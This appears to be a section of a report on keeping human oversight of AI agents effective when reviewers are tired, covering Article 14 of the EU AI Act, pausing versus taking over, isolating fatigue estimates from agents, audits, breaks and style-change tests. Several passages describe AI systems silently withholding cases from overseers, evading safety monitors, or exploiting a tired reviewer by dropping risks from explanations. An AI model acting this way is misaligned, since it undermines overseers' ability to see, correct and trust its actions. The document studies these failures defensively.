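Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output and to stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

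The article describes what an overseer should be able to do, but it sets no maximum workload and does not specify how a system should respond if it estimates that the overseer is exhausted. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks provide little guidance on whether people can realistically meet these demands at each decision. A reviewer with a working stop button and every power the article lists may still catch almost no errors when handling a thousand requests a day.

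The article also makes it harder to justify a system that silently withholds cases from an overseer it rates poorly, because nobody can override a decision they don't know about. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent.

### Responding to doubt with more caution

A deferral system handles more cases itself when it rates the expert lower. Reid and colleagues recommend the opposite response to overloaded reviewers. If a reviewer's load became too high, the system would slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The organisation would set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and track measures such as approvals per hour, time spent on each request and the share of planted errors caught. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver when there is a flood of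 escalations.

Pausing or adding a reviewer does less damage than taking over when the fatigue estimate is wrong. Suppose the fatigue classifier described earlier, which is right 83 percent of the time, monitors an overseer who is tired for 10 hours out of 100. It would report fatigue in about 24 of the 100 hours, and the overseer would be alert in 15 of those 24. A system that took over after each report would lose 15 hours of alert oversight to avoid 8 hours of tired oversight. If it paused or added a reviewer instead, the mistaken reports would cause delay and extra work, but an alert person would still see the cases.

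Pausing is not always possible, since some systems can't stop safely and some decisions can't wait. A second reviewer adds little if both people make the same mistakes. If two tired reviewers each catch 60 percent of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, together they catch 84 percent. If both rely on the agent's summary, they may catch no more than one of them would alone.

Turan would let a system take over some kinds of decision, but only with the person's consent. The person would choose which kinds after seeing data comparing the system's reliability with their own, and could withdraw consent at any time. This arrangement works best if the person chooses while rested, because someone worn out by requests may agree to anything that reduces their number.

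### Keeping the estimate away from the agent

Designers can also separate the component that estimates the overseer's state from the agent that needs approval. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping safety monitors' scores out of the agents' training signal, so that training does not reward agents for evading the monitors. The same rule could apply to estimates of fatigue, though they do not discuss these. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, a separate component called a legal interlock issues each escalation, which the agent can't generate, suppress or avoid.

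The software around the agent has to enforce this separation. Turan notes that in his system the agent asks for approval because its configuration tells it to. For stronger protection, the agent would have no direct access to files, networks or live systems, and every action would have to pass through the component that checks it.

An agent might be able to infer from short replies or fast approvals that a person is tired. The model that Williams and colleagues trained needed only contextual cues to recognise susceptible users. Designers can limit such cues, for example by not telling the agent how long the reviewer took. They can also avoid training the agent on approvals that nobody has checked.

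### Audits, breaks and changes in style

Random audits can reveal that a system has wrongly stopped consulting its overseer, because they select cases regardless of the system's estimate of that person. If a classifier starts getting 10 percent of its cases wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain five errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.5 percent. Audits this small are much less useful for rare failures, which can take a sample of thousands to find, as in the earlier example of unflagged actions.

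Mitchell and colleagues recommend auditing both the person and the agent, by re-examining past decisions and comparing the agent's summaries with the raw record of what it did. Reid and colleagues suggest a test of whether overseers miss problems because they are overloaded or because the cases are difficult. People first examine a set of past cases with enough time to be thorough, and the organisation then measures how many of the same problems overseers catch under their normal workload. Reid and colleagues would also ask reviewers to reconstruct completed work, including why each step happened and where they could have intervened.

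Breaks have better experimental support than most of these proposals, since a half-hour's rest fully restored the performance of Mackworth's observers. Scheduled breaks also require no estimate of anyone's state, so they give an agent nothing to exploit. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforcing them, and rotating people between work with and without AI to preserve their skills. Reid and colleagues propose reserving a share of decisions for people, for the same reason. Neither group has tested how much unaided work a person needs to remain a competent overseer.

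Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would help but would not make these measures unnecessary, because people seldom study explanations closely, and an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. No interface can fully make up for a session that is too long. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike designs that reduce overreliance, so a company that judged its product by user satisfaction might remove effective safeguards.

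Mitchell and colleagues' most specific response to the feedback loop is to check whether an agent's style changes as its user tires. An organisation would track whether the agent's output became more confident, easier to skim or denser as the user showed more signs of fatigue. They propose this as a new idea and have not tested it. A correlation would be hard to interpret, because long, dense output could itself tire the user, and a well-designed agent might shorten its messages to help someone already tired.

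Automated detection also has limits. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognise when an assistant was exploiting a customer's situation to promote an option. Given only the assistant's reply, the programs were right 79 percent of the time, but they did worse on customer weaknesses that were not in their training data. A detector trained to spot the exploitation of money trouble might therefore miss the exploitation of fatigue.

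The matched messages in that study suggest a more direct test. Developers could give an agent the same task twice, changing only the signs that its overseer is tired, and compare the plans and explanations it produces. The agent would be adapting to the overseer if its explanation became shorter but still mentioned every serious risk, whereas leaving out those risks would weaken oversight by making approval easier.
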